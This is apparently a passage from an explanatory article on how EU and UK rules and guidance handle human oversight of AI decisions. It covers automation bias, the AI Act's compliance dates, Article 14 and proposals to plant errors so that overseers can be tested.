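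People can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it, just as people in Vicente and Matute's experiments could notice the AI's mistakes and still follow them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when overseers recognise automation bias or when oversight is effective. An office with results from a four-version trial could at least show how often its staff reject wrong advice, which is better evidence that oversight works than a record of course attendance.

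The requirements do not apply yet. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and could include a clinic's software. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a study of nurses at a Romanian hospital, describes the hospital's AI for detecting deteriorating patients as likely to fall under Annex I.

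Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that bought its AI in 2026 and never changed it would therefore have until then to comply.

Article 14 does not mention planted errors or require users to decide before they see the AI's answer. Its most specific rule on human checking concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

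The EDPS's guidance goes further, though it explicitly offers no legal interpretation. It suggests recording the operator's own decision first, to help detect automation bias, and exposing operators to system failures in training. It also recommends "awareness checkpoints" such as simulated anomalies, citing the fictional threats in airport baggage. The EDPS claims that their unpredictability prevents complacency, but the airport study by Buser and colleagues could not establish that.

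The guide to human oversight by Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), comes close to recommending planted errors by name. It lists "Awareness. Forced error" among its measures for meeting Article 14, but is not legally binding. In the UK, the ICO's "mystery shopping" exercises are also optional. A draft impact assessment by ICO (2026) found that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance it accompanies was still a draft in May 2026.

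None of these laws or guides requires an organisation to plant errors in an AI's advice. The closest binding precedent is the EU's training rule for baggage screeners who catch too few fictional threats.
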